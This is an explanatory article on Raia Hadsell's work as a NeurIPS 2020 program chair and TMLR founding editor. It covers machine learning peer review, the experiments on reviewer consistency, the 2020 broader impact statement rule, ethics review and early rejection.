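# Raia Hadsell as NeurIPS 2020 program chair and founding editor of Transactions on Machine Learning Research

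## Hadsell's two posts and how machine learning papers are reviewed

Raia Hadsell is a computer scientist and a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where she co-leads the Frontier AI unit, according to MIT Technology Review's *Raia Hadsell*. She studied religion and philosophy at Reed College, took a doctorate under Yann LeCun at New York University and joined DeepMind in 2014. She researches robots and continual learning, the problem of teaching a neural network a new task without it forgetting the last one. Air Street Press' *Announcing Raia Hadsell (Google DeepMind) at RAAIS 2026* singles out her 2017 work on elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects the parts of a network most important to what it has already learned. In 2020 she was one of four program chairs of NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. Program chairs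 design and run a conference's paper reviewing and are responsible for its decisions. In 2022 and 2023 she was one of three founding editors-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that opened for submissions on 24 March 2022. TMLR announced on 12 January 2024 that Naila Murray of Meta was replacing her, and Hadsell now sits on the journal's advisory board.

Hadsell shared both posts. The other program chairs of NeurIPS 2020 were Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, and Hugo Larochelle oversaw the whole conference as general chair. Larochelle and Kyunghyun Cho of New York University were the other two founding editors of TMLR.

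In both posts, Hadsell helped decide how machine learning research gets published. For NeurIPS 2020, she and her colleagues required authors to write about the effects of their work on society, added an ethics review, and let senior researchers reject weak papers before review. At TMLR, the editors asked reviewers to judge mainly whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, rather than how important the paper is.

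### Why conferences carry so much weight

Machine learning researchers usually publish their work as conference papers, whereas researchers in most other sciences publish in journals and use conferences to discuss work in progress. Authors submit a full paper, other researchers review it, and the conference rejects most submissions and publishes the rest in its proceedings. This suits a fast-moving field because the conference has to make its decisions before it meets. For papers submitted in early June 2020, NeurIPS announced its decisions by late September.

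A place in the proceedings is also a credential. The organisers of ICML, another of the field's main conferences, wrote in *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process* that they studied their own reviewing because publications in top venues often significantly affect researchers' careers. Some papers also matter well outside the field. OpenAI's paper describing GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was one of three that won best paper at NeurIPS 2020.

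The drawback is that NeurIPS takes submissions once a year and gives a single verdict, with no second round in which the same reviewers can assess a revised paper. Researchers whose paper is rejected normally revise it and submit it to the next conference, where new reviewers start over.

### One paper's route through NeurIPS 2020

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required researchers to register an abstract by 27 May and upload the paper by 5 June. They had eight pages for the content, plus extra pages for references and the new broader impact statement, which covered the work's possible good and bad effects on society. If another venue had rejected the paper in the previous twelve months, they had to say so and summarise what they had changed. Because the conference was short of reviewers, every co-author had to be available to review other people's papers.

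The paper went first to an area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, in this case around 20. Area chairs spent two weeks in June identifying papers that looked very likely to be rejected. Senior area chairs, who each oversee several area chairs, then checked their choices. This process was called early rejection or desk rejection, and NeurIPS dropped it the following year (NeurIPS, 2021).

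If the robot paper survived early rejection, it went to reviewers. NeurIPS (2020) gave each reviewer about four to six papers, unless they had asked for fewer, and they had from 6 to 24 July to write their reviews. Reviewing was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. Area chairs could not see the authors' names either, but senior area chairs could once early rejection was over, and so could the program chairs.

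The call for papers listed four criteria: technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. So a paper with no mistakes could still be rejected because its reviewers found it unoriginal or unimportant. Reviewers are more likely to disagree about whether a paper is important than about whether a proof works, and TMLR later built its standard around "technical correctness over subjective significance".

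In August the authors had a week to read the reviews and write a one-page response. The area chair did most of the work after that. NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020) required the area chair to start a discussion among the reviewers, keep it going, and grade each review on whether it met expectations. (The best 8% of reviewers won free registration, and the worst risked not being invited again.) The area chair then wrote a meta-review explaining the decision to the authors. An area chair could go against the reviewers, but only after reading the paper in depth, justifying the choice in writing and getting the senior area chair's approval.

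Senior area chairs each oversaw about seven area chairs. Part of their job was to compare decisions across area chairs, so that a paper was not rejected just because its area chair was strict. From 4 to 17 September they went through the proposed decisions with the program chairs, and authors heard the result on 25 September. The process ran on submission software, email and a few video calls, with no in-person meetings.

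The awards announcement from NeurIPS (2020) gives the number of senior area chairs as 64. With seven area chairs under each and 20 papers per area chair, that comes to about 9,000 papers, roughly the number the conference received. Split among the four program chairs, the submissions came to some 2,400 each, with two weeks for the final decisions. Hadsell can't have read more than a small fraction of them. She probably influenced the typical paper through the rules on what authors had to include, what reviewers were to look for and who could reject a paper at which stage.

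### The scale of the 2020 conference

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and accepted 1,898 of them, or 20%, according to its official fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2020). Other counts of the accepted papers go up to 1,903. Paper Copilot, a site that collects conference statistics, lists 6,743 submissions for 2019, so submissions grew by about 40% in a year. The number of accepted papers grew by a third, so the acceptance rate fell by about one percentage point.

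More papers dropped out along the way than one would guess from the headline acceptance rate. Yuan (2020) reported the program chairs' figures in *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List*. Authors registered 12,115 abstracts, and more than a fifth of these never became full papers. Another 184 papers dropped out because the authors withdrew them or broke a rule, such as the page limit. About 11% were rejected early. That left 8,186 papers for the reviewers, and the conference accepted roughly 23% of those.

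NeurIPS had been growing like this for years. Its attendance rose from 1,354 in 2010 to 13,000 in 2019, the last meeting before the pandemic moved it online. A conference cannot simply add reviewers as submissions grow, since most reviewers are also authors and the newest authors are the least experienced at judging papers. The program chairs gave the growing number of submissions as their reason for trying early rejection and for requiring every author to review if asked.

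The pressure on reviewing has not eased. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track, which required 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs. More area chairs than before had nominated themselves and were new to the role.

### How much of a decision is chance

Two days after the NeurIPS 2020 decisions came out, the researcher Eric Jang wrote that everyone in the field knew acceptance was "something of a weighted dice roll". *My Criteria for Reviewing Papers* (Jang, 2020) attributes this to reviewers valuing different things in a paper. NeurIPS organisers have tested how much acceptance depends on chance by having two committees judge the same papers, once before Hadsell's year and once just after it.

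Program chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first test in 2014. They split their program committee into two groups and gave both the same 166 papers, a tenth of all submissions. Each group worked independently and aimed to accept about 23%. Cortes and Lawrence revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Both groups accepted 22 of the papers and rejected 101. They disagreed on the remaining 43, or 26%. The second group rejected 22 of the 44 papers that the first group accepted.

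*How Objective is Peer Review?* (2020) gives the overlap between the two accepted lists as 43% rather than half. The difference seems to come from the denominator. Assuming each half accepted exactly its target of 23% gives about 43%, but both accepted slightly more.

The two halves agreed more often on rejections. The second half turned down 101 (83%) of the 122 papers that the first half turned down. Some of that agreement is expected by chance because most papers are rejected, but Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they followed the papers for seven years. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers, most of which came out elsewhere. They concluded that the 2014 process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, and that the field should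 put less weight on top conference papers when judging individual researchers.

The 2021 program chairs repeated the test with five times as many papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and colleagues describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). The chairs picked about a tenth of the submissions at random, 882 papers in the end, and made a copy of each. The original and the copy had different reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs. The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers.

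Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers by lottery would disagree on 2 × 0.23 × 0.77 of them, or about 35%. The actual disagreement was 23%, so reviewing did better than a lottery, though probably not by as much as most authors would hope. As in 2014, about half of the accepted list would have changed if the conference had run the process again.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also found evidence that accepting fewer papers would make the conference's decisions more arbitrary. A likely reason is that committees agree fairly well about which papers are weak, but much less about which of the good ones are best. A stricter standard would require more choices among the good papers, where taste matters most. They advised authors not to be too discouraged by a rejection.

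The title of their paper asks whether growth had made things worse. On this evidence it had not, at least up to 2021. Submissions had risen more than fivefold since 2014, while disagreement went from 26% to 23%. That drop isn't evidence of improvement, because the 2014 figure is based on a sample of 166 papers and is uncertain by six or seven points in each direction. The 2025 chairs, however, think that scale adds noise. They point to inexperienced reviewers and to new topics that few people are qualified to review yet. These reasons are plausible but are not measurements, and the conference has more than doubled in size since the last experiment.

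The 2020 conference took place between the two tests. If its reviewing was about as consistent as in those years, a second set of committees would have replaced about 900 of its 1,898 accepted papers. The chairs added new requirements, and a new way to be rejected, to a process in which decisions already depended heavily on who happened to read each paper.

### What Hadsell's signature shows

Hadsell shares the credit or blame for all of this with others, though some biographies suggest otherwise. AI Engineer, which hosts a talk of hers, correctly says that she co-founded TMLR with Cho and Larochelle. CERN's *Frontier of Intelligence*, the notice of a talk she gave, calls her "the founder and first Editor-in-Chief" of the journal. Air Street Press, writing in 2026, describes her as still in the job, but TMLR's list of past editors shows that her term ended in 2023. The list names three people,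 all of whom started in 2022.

All four program chairs and Larochelle signed the 2020 call for papers, which contains the rules on impact statements and early rejection and the warning that a paper could be rejected on ethical grounds. Most of what came out of either post is joint work of this kind. A joint signature is good evidence that Hadsell endorsed a rule, especially as she then helped to run it, but it doesn't show that the idea was hers or that she preferred it to the alternatives. Evidence of her own reasoning has to come from what she said or wrote under her name alone, and there is much less of that. Larochelle also held a senior post in both ventures, so where TMLR seems to address a problem from NeurIPS 2020, the connection may be due to him as much as to her.

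## The broader impact statement required in 2020

In 2021 Hadsell discussed the broader impact statement in a talk on ethical AI at the Lesbians Who Tech Pride Summit, an online event. VentureBeat reported that as program chair she "initiated two changes" to reviewing. She recruited ethics advisers to comment on controversial papers, and she required every author to write the statement, which was also meant to cover ways of limiting any harm. "Initiated" is the reporter's word, and the article doesn't quote Hadsell claiming the idea, but it is still the best evidence that she pushed for the rule and didn't merely agree to it.

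Hadsell explained her reasons with a story about a colleague who had written a paper on a new algorithm. The colleague declined to discuss its future impacts, saying that as a scientist and not an ethicist, they "can't speculate about the future". Hadsell argued that such papers already speculate. If an author writes that an algorithm could cure cancer or mitigate climate change, she said (admitting that she was "exaggerating a bit"), "that proves you can speculate about the future". Her point about consistency seems right, but it doesn't settle whether researchers are any good at predicting harm, which was the subject of much of the later argument.

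Hadsell's thesis in the talk was that "responsible AI is a job for all". She complained that researchers "tend to reject responsibility and accountability" for what AI does to society. She acknowledged that fundamental research can seem far from any product, but gave the example of an algorithm used for both deepfakes and weather prediction. According to the reporter's paraphrase, she wanted to change the research culture to include checks and balances.

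Hadsell said she "didn't make a lot of friends" with the new rule, though some authors later told her that writing the statement was valuable and even gave them new research directions. She called it "only a start" and warned that such statements could turn into "tick-box formalities". Audience members asked how researchers could speak up about harms when Google had just fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team and says she lost her job after refusing to retract research on the risks of large language models. Hadsell said she knew only what was public, and that everyone should have the chance to speak about the ethics and risks of AI. The question was fair to ask her, since many of the people her disclosure rule covered worked for companies like hers.

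### What authors had to write

In the call for papers, NeurIPS described the statement in only two sentences, asking authors to cover the "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" of their work. NeurIPS (2020) gave the details in a list of questions and answers for authors. The section went before the references and didn't count towards the page limit. Authors whose work was very theoretical, or too general to have a particular application in view, could write that the discussion was "not applicable". NeurIPS supplied a sentence for them to use: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

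The organisers were less clear about when the statement was due. In February 2020 the conference's communications chair, Michael Littman, told VentureBeat (2020) that statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to protect double-blind reviewing. But in their answers for authors, the organisers required the section in the submission. Either the plan changed that spring or Littman was wrong. Some authors evidently missed or ignored the instruction, because about 9% of submissions lacked the section.

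The organisers also sent mixed signals about how much the statement mattered. Reviewers had to check whether a paper adequately addressed its broader impact, but the conference could not reject a paper because of that section alone. The call for papers separately allowed rejection on ethical grounds, for example if a method's primary purpose was to injure people. The two rules are compatible, but an author might reasonably worry that a frank account of possible harms would draw a reviewer's attention to them, and that a bland one was safer.

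### Where the idea came from

In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues published a proposal, *It's Time to Do Something*, on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. They wanted peer review to require authors to discuss the negative effects of their work as well as the positive ones. Their aims included making those effects more visible to the research community and encouraging research on how to reduce the harm. NeurIPS linked to the proposal as background reading for its authors, along with a shorter guide by Hecht and another from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then based in Oxford.

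Funding agencies were already using similar language. The US National Science Foundation judges grant applications partly on their "broader impacts", meaning benefits to society. The shared name may have misled some NeurIPS authors into treating the section as another place to advertise their work.

### Objections and replies

Roger Grosse, a researcher at the Vector Institute in Toronto, objected as soon as NeurIPS announced the rule. According to VentureBeat, Grosse predicted that the rule would "lead to trivialization of important issues" and thought social impact was best left to researchers who specialise in it. Grosse also suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors publish statements about their own impact.

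Joe Redmon, co-creator of the widely used object-detection system YOLO, replied directly to Grosse. Redmon had given up computer vision research because of its possible dangers, and said that almost no work on facial recognition would get published if researchers took its effects seriously. Deborah Raji of the AI Now Institute at New York University told the reporter that leaving such questions to specialists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". Raji argued that companies turn papers into products so fast that researchers need to think about how others will use their work. She attributed some of the alarm to training that gives computer scientists no vocabulary for the subject, and added that "ultimately it's not that big a deal".

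Grosse and Raji disagreed less than it appears. Raji argued that researchers have a duty to think about consequences, and Grosse mainly complained about what they would write if a conference forced them to. Someone could accept both points and conclude that researchers have this duty but a compulsory paragraph is a poor way to fulfill it.

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) gave a more systematic account of what might go right or wrong with the rule. It compared the rule with older schemes, such as the boards that approve research on human subjects. Those boards consider direct effects on participants before the research begins, whereas NeurIPS asked about any effect on society once the work was finished and little except the text could be changed.

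Prunkl and colleagues thought that researchers know the limits of their own methods and could warn of problems before regulators notice them. They also thought that writing the statement might steer some researchers towards different projects. They worried that statements would be uninformed or biased, that they would falsely reassure readers, and that researchers would come to see ethics as something to add at the end. They noted that company employees have a particular incentive to choose minor risks to discuss.

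Prunkl and colleagues cite a discouraging precedent, in which a British funding agency asked nanoscience researchers to list the environmental, health and social risks of their proposed projects. Very few applicants mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about small matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who did better had brought in specialists from other fields. Prunkl and colleagues recommended clearer guidance, outside experts in the review process, and prizes for good impact statements.

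### How authors went about it

Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault of Element AI ran an anonymous online survey during the 2020 review cycle. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), they report on 50 replies, 37 of them from people who had submitted a paper. Thirty-one of those 37 wrote the statement with their co-authors and no outside help. The great majority spent less than two hours on it.

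More than three quarters of the submitters believed that the statement had played no part in the decision on their paper, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. Among all respondents, 56% disagreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, and 44% agreed. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said the exercise had made them reflect, which fits what Hadsell heard from authors afterwards. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and self-selected. The responses suggest that authors saw little reason to spend long on the task, and 92% of respondents said that examples would have helped.

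### What the statements contained

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted passages from the statements into themes. They went through the accepted papers in random order and stopped at 300 because new statements were adding little. Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30% of statements. Bias or fairness came up in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and effects on jobs in 6%.

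Efficiency is an odd theme to have ranked first in a section about society. Some authors connected it to lower energy use or to cheaper access for people without large computers, but others treated a faster algorithm as a benefit in itself. Nanayakkara and colleagues also found statements that listed only benefits, and others that praised the work at length before conceding in the final sentence that someone could misuse it. One paper on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, ended by noting that any such method, including its own, might have military uses.

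Some authors also suggested what to do about the risks. About a fifth of the statements contained advice on using the technology safely, such as checking that a model's assumptions hold before relying on it. Only 24% indicated who should act, such as policymakers, companies, other researchers or the authors themselves.

For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from every accepted paper, 1,898 in all, and measured their length. (Carolyn Ashurst had also co-written the Oxford guide for authors.) They treated anything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements by hand. By their count, 185 papers, or 10%, opted out. They had to make a judgement on 74 ambiguous short statements, but the opt-out rate stays between 7% and 11% however those are classified.

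| Subject area | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Three quarters of the theory papers included a statement, although NeurIPS had explicitly allowed theorists to skip it. That is the best result for the rule's defenders. The average length is less impressive, at about seven sentences, and the shortest statements were just the words "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis, and most research groups could not spare people for this. Statements in computer vision, the field Redmon had left over its dangers, averaged 166 words, slightly below the conference average.

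Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to test whether authors were as willing to discuss harms as benefits. Words for "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and words for "negative" 3.6 times. Words for "limitation" appeared in 37% of statements, and words for "strength" in 60%. They call the method crude, and it misses implied benefits, such as when an author mentions a use in hospitals, so the true tilt towards benefits may well be larger. Nanayakkara and colleagues found the same tilt by reading the statements.

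Grosse was right about many of the statements, though "trivialization" is too harsh for them as a whole. Ashurst and colleagues blame the incentives, since NeurIPS made the section compulsory but set no standard of quality for it, and authors gained nothing by doing it well. The researchers also caution against judging the idea on a single year, in which authors had little warning and few examples to follow.

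### The checklist that replaced it

NeurIPS dropped the requirement after one year. The 2021 program chairs surveyed authors, consulted other research communities and concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on responsible research, most of which covers matters such as reproducibility. The checklist included the question, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put that discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. The chairs allowed an extra page to compensate, though authors could use it for other material.

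Most authors stopped writing about impact in 2021. Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos, who had worked on the study of the 2020 statements, joined Liu, Nanayakkara and others to examine the 2021 papers. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* reports that the group searched the papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. About 90% of the 2020 papers had contained at least an attempt. The search may have missed some discussions, since the group checked only a dozen of the papers where it found none. But even if it missed a discussion in a tenth of all the papers it passed over, the share would be only about 40%.

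Liu and colleagues read 231 of the statements that authors continued to write voluntarily and found little sign that they were better than the required ones. Although NeurIPS now asked specifically about negative impacts, 84 of the statements focused on positive ones. Only 26 proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five put one into practice. Authors often attributed the danger to malicious users or biased data rather than their own work, or left practitioners to deal with it. The typical statement in the body of a paper was also a little shorter than in 2020, at 113 words compared with 136.

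The comparison suggests that requiring statements greatly increased their number but did little for their quality. The drop is discouraging for someone with Hadsell's aim of changing a culture, because after a year of practice most authors had not formed a habit of writing statements without being required to.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS has kept the checklist. Under its 2026 handbook, authors must complete it but need no section titled "broader impacts". NeurIPS (2026) still expects them to consider possible harms, and any discussion must fit within the nine-page limit. The rule was the same in 2025. That year NeurIPS also told reviewers that authors who are open about limitations and possible harms should be "rewarded rather than punished".

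ICML still requires a broader impact statement. For its 2026 meeting, ICML (2026) required a separate section in almost exactly the words that Hadsell and her colleagues used in 2020, and referred authors to a writing guide made for NeurIPS 2020. ICML also wants authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material to address the matter there. Yet authors whose work raises only familiar issues may copy a stock sentence saying that there are many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here", which is very close to the tick-box formality that Hadsell warned about. As a mild deterrent, ICML reminds authors that the sentence will be apparent if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

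Other venues take an approach between these two. Whether TMLR requires a statement depends on the work's risks. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language processing, took most of its checklist from the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and also asks authors to discuss societal impact in the paper. Starting with the EMNLP conference in 2025, it has published the completed checklists of accepted papers as appendices.

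## Ethics review and early rejection at NeurIPS 2020

Authors assessed their own work in the broader impact statement, and nobody could reject a paper over that section alone. The conference also added ethics review and early rejection in 2020. Ethics reviewers looked at 13 papers, and the conference rejected four of them. Early rejection removed about a thousand papers.

### How a paper reached the ethics reviewers

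Ethics review started with a yes-or-no question on the review form. According to NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers had to say whether a submission raised ethical concerns, for example because its data reinforced unfair bias or because its main purpose was to cause injury. A reviewer who answered yes gave a short explanation but was not supposed to let the concern affect the paper's score. The concern went further only if the area chair shared it.

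A flagged paper went to the ethics reviewers only if it also had strong technical reviews. The program chairs explained this in a joint report on the year's reviewing, which Prunkl and colleagues list under all four names, including Hadsell's. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes the passage. The condition spared the ethics reviewers from working on papers that would be rejected anyway. It also meant that a troubling but mediocre paper got an ordinary rejection and no advice from an ethicist.

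The chairs appointed Iason Gabriel as ethics adviser. Gabriel, like Hadsell, worked at DeepMind, according to the programme in Partnership on AI's *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*. They also invited 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in areas such as AI policy and fairness. In February 2020 the communications chair, Michael Littman, said that a flagged paper could get in only with a positive assessment from them, which seemed to give them a veto, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020). The chairs later said they rejected papers only after an assessment that also involved the original reviewers, the area chair, the senior area chair and themselves.

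Thirteen papers went through the whole process. The chairs rejected four, accepted seven on conditions, and presumably accepted the other two without conditions. The area chair had to check the final version of each conditionally accepted paper before the acceptance became final. Some authors had to rewrite their impact statement to discuss the risks clearly. Others had to change the research, for instance by removing a problematic dataset.

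Ethics reviewers assessed only 13 of the 9,467 papers (0.14%), and four of those were rejected (0.04% of the total). But at least 11 of the 13 faced consequences. The chairs, who were judging their own experiment, called the review "a successful and important addition" and praised the quality of the assessments.

In its 2020 call for papers, NeurIPS reserved the right to reject submissions for ethical reasons "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", and the chairs used that right to reject four papers with strong technical reviews. Liu and colleagues later wrote that NeurIPS could not reject papers on ethical grounds alone until 2021. They may have been thinking of a separate 2020 rule that protected authors from rejection over a poor impact statement.

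### Domingos, Fortnow and the missing criteria

In December 2020 Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, attacked the ethics review on Twitter. GeekWire quotes him asking, "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?" He also asked since when it had been the job of scientific conferences to police the ethics of technical papers.

Some conferences have judged the ethics of papers themselves since at least 2015. Prunkl and colleagues point out that several conferences on computer networks reserve the right to do this, on top of requiring approval from a university board. The best-known case is a paper submitted to SIGCOMM, for which researchers had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. After long debates, the committee published it with a statement at the top about the ethical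 controversy. Machine learning had not yet agreed on its ethical norms in 2020, and Prunkl and colleagues take the SIGCOMM case as a warning that ethical oversight works less well in such fields.

Domingos's question about bias got weaker answers, and none of the replies GeekWire reports describes a safeguard against biased ethics reviewers. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, replied that "qualitative methods have rigor" and that people like Domingos dismiss skills they don't have. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it "absolutely essential" to consider the ethical impact of research, but found it hard to disagree with Domingos about online attacks and the refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas. By then the dispute also covered Timnit Gebru's departure from Google and the conference's change of name, and Domingos's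 old department had publicly criticised his conduct.

Domingos weakened his case by describing algorithms as "mathematically incapable of bias" in an article for The Spectator Australia (2020). A model trained on biased records can reproduce the bias, and Nathan Colaner, who teaches AI ethics at Seattle University, told GeekWire that there was "no legitimate debate to be had" on whether algorithms are neutral. Even someone who rejects Domingos's claim could reasonably ask how the conference chose and checked its ethics reviewers. Domingos also told GeekWire that political correctness was "progressively" strangling machine learning. Four rejections are weak evidence for that, though authors may also have avoided topics they expected to cause trouble, and the count would not include those cases.

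Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, raised a narrower worry in the *Computational Complexity* post. He had himself proposed an ethics board for his own field in 2014, mainly to deal with plagiarism and disputes over credit. But he could not tell from the chairs' report why they had rejected the four papers. He accepted that there could be good reasons, such as a breach of professional ethics or results based on biased data, but saw "a fine line" between those and rejecting papers "because you don't like the outcome or the questions they ask". A commenter who signed as "bill g." asked whether the criteria were transparent and said it would be ironic if they were not.

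Authors submitting to NeurIPS 2020 had little public guidance on what would count as an ethical problem. The call for papers had one sentence of detail, with the same examples as the review form, and authors could not see the fuller guidelines given to ethics reviewers. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) concede in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* that the conference previously had no public guidance on the question. They started from the 2020 reviewers' guidelines and published the new version. One part covers possible harm to society, such as injury or environmental damage, and the other covers research practice, such as whether people consented to the use of their data. Gabriel helped to draft them, as did Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who had been a program chair with Hadsell in 2020 and was general chair in 2021.

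This is a good reply to Fortnow, though it came a year late. It doesn't help the researchers who wrote the four rejected papers, and it doesn't show that two ethics reviewers would apply the published criteria the same way.

### Ethics review since 2021

The 2021 organisers sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even those unlikely to be accepted. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) describe the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive" and say that the goal was "not to police submissions". Domingos also used the word "police". Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers, about 20 times as many as the ethics reviewers had seen in 2020. Most of the increase probably came from dropping the two filters.

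After the ethics review, the chairs accepted eight papers on conditions that their authors then met. They rejected one paper because its authors could not realistically have made the required changes before the deadline for final versions. Common problems included datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, data collected without consent and security holes that researchers had not reported to the organisation affected. In many cases the ethics reviewers recommended only a fuller discussion in the paper, and in others they asked for bigger changes, such as more experiments or a different dataset. Liu and colleagues note that the conference checked whether authors had followed the advice only when acceptance depended on it.

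Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the flagging was inconsistent. For 97% of the flagged papers, only one reviewer had raised a concern. In the 2021 experiment, two committees judged the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. That was still more than the overlap of less than one paper expected by chance.

The ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. Among papers with two ethics reviews, the reviewers split on about 26%. Both found no ethical issue in about 35%, and neither cleared the paper in the remaining 39% or so. Some regular reviewers had flagged papers for ethics review merely because they disliked them, for example because the results were badly presented. Others had missed papers on face generation and surveillance, which the chairs found late by searching for keywords. This suggests that in 2020, too, luck partly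 determined which papers reached the ethics reviewers, but it does not show the ideological bias that Domingos feared.

| Year | Papers | Share of submissions | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 assessed | 0.1% | 22 |
| 2021 | 265 flagged | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 474 flagged | 4.4% | 128 |
| 2023 | 502 flagged | 3.8% | 396 |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023) and include a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, where ethical problems are more common. For 2022, NeurIPS (2023) lists 362 flagged papers in the main track and 112 in the datasets track, but *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) had reported 419 and 81, or 500 in all. By that earlier count, the number of flagged papers hardly changed from 2022 to 2023.

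In 2022, 103 of the 419 main-track papers turned out to have no apparent ethical issue. The datasets track had 31 papers with confirmed problems. The ethics chairs considered the problems in four of these serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, and left the decision to the chairs of that track. People were still asking whether ethical issues alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper, and Luccioni and colleagues left the question to an open discussion at the conference. They also report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started their own ethics reviews, citing the NeurIPS process as an impetus.

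In April 2023, NeurIPS adopted a formal code of ethics, which *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023) describes as the result of a multi-year effort. That year's ethics chairs took the fall in the flag rate, from 4.37% to 3.77%, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. A change in the flagging process could also explain the fall. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without saying what was wrong with it, and they did so for 80 papers in the main track. In 2023 they had to choose at least one area of concern, which probably discouraged some reviewers from flagging papers without much thought. The same change may explain part of the rise in flags for discrimination and bias, from 47 papers to 122.

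NeurIPS still runs an ethics review. For 2024, it limited ethics reviewers mainly to the risks that the ordinary reviewers had flagged. Under the 2026 rules, it does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors can choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers (NeurIPS, 2026). The chairs of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, also screened 190 flagged papers in 2023, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* follows flagged papers as their authors resubmit them. It points out that earlier studies looked at single review cycles or at ethical practice in general. They did not ask whether ethics reviews change the research itself, which is the most important question about a process meant to be educational.

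### Early rejection

The program chairs adopted early rejection to save reviewers' time. "We wish that every paper could be fully reviewed," they wrote in a post quoted in Synced's *Poorly-Explained NeurIPS 2020 Desk-Rejects Peeve ML Researchers* (2020), but the growth of the field had made that difficult. If each paper needs three reviews, removing a thousand papers saves about 3,000 reviews, or the work of 600 reviewers with five papers each.

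Area chairs read their 20 or so papers only lightly before nominating some for rejection, so one person's impression had a large influence, even with a senior area chair checking. IJCAI, a general AI conference that also tried early rejection in 2020, assigned seven or ten senior committee members to judge each paper, according to its *Lessons learned from Summary Reject phase*.

Authors were notified in July, and many were angry at how little explanation they got. Sinead Williamson, a statistician at the University of Texas at Austin, received only a ticked box. She had hoped to use the reviews to improve her paper, and wrote, "It's the lack of feedback that rankles." Williamson was also an area chair and had rejected two papers early herself, about the number expected from a batch of 20. She had written as much to those authors as the form allowed, which she called "common courtesy".

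The form that area chairs filled in was a large part of the problem. D.J. Sutherland of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago told Synced that area chairs ticked boxes next to one-sentence reasons, and could write their own only by choosing "other reasons" further down the list. The Chinese AI news site 机器之心 (2020) reported that Xie Lingxi, a researcher at Huawei, had what he considered his best paper of the year rejected. His rejection note gave two reasons. The first was that the paper lacked a significant contribution, "for example" because the method was incremental, the gains were small or the theory varied known results. The second was that it had too little evidence or lacked important baselines, meaning comparisons with existing methods. Xie found that other rejected authors had received the same text. When he complained to the organisers, he received a template reply.

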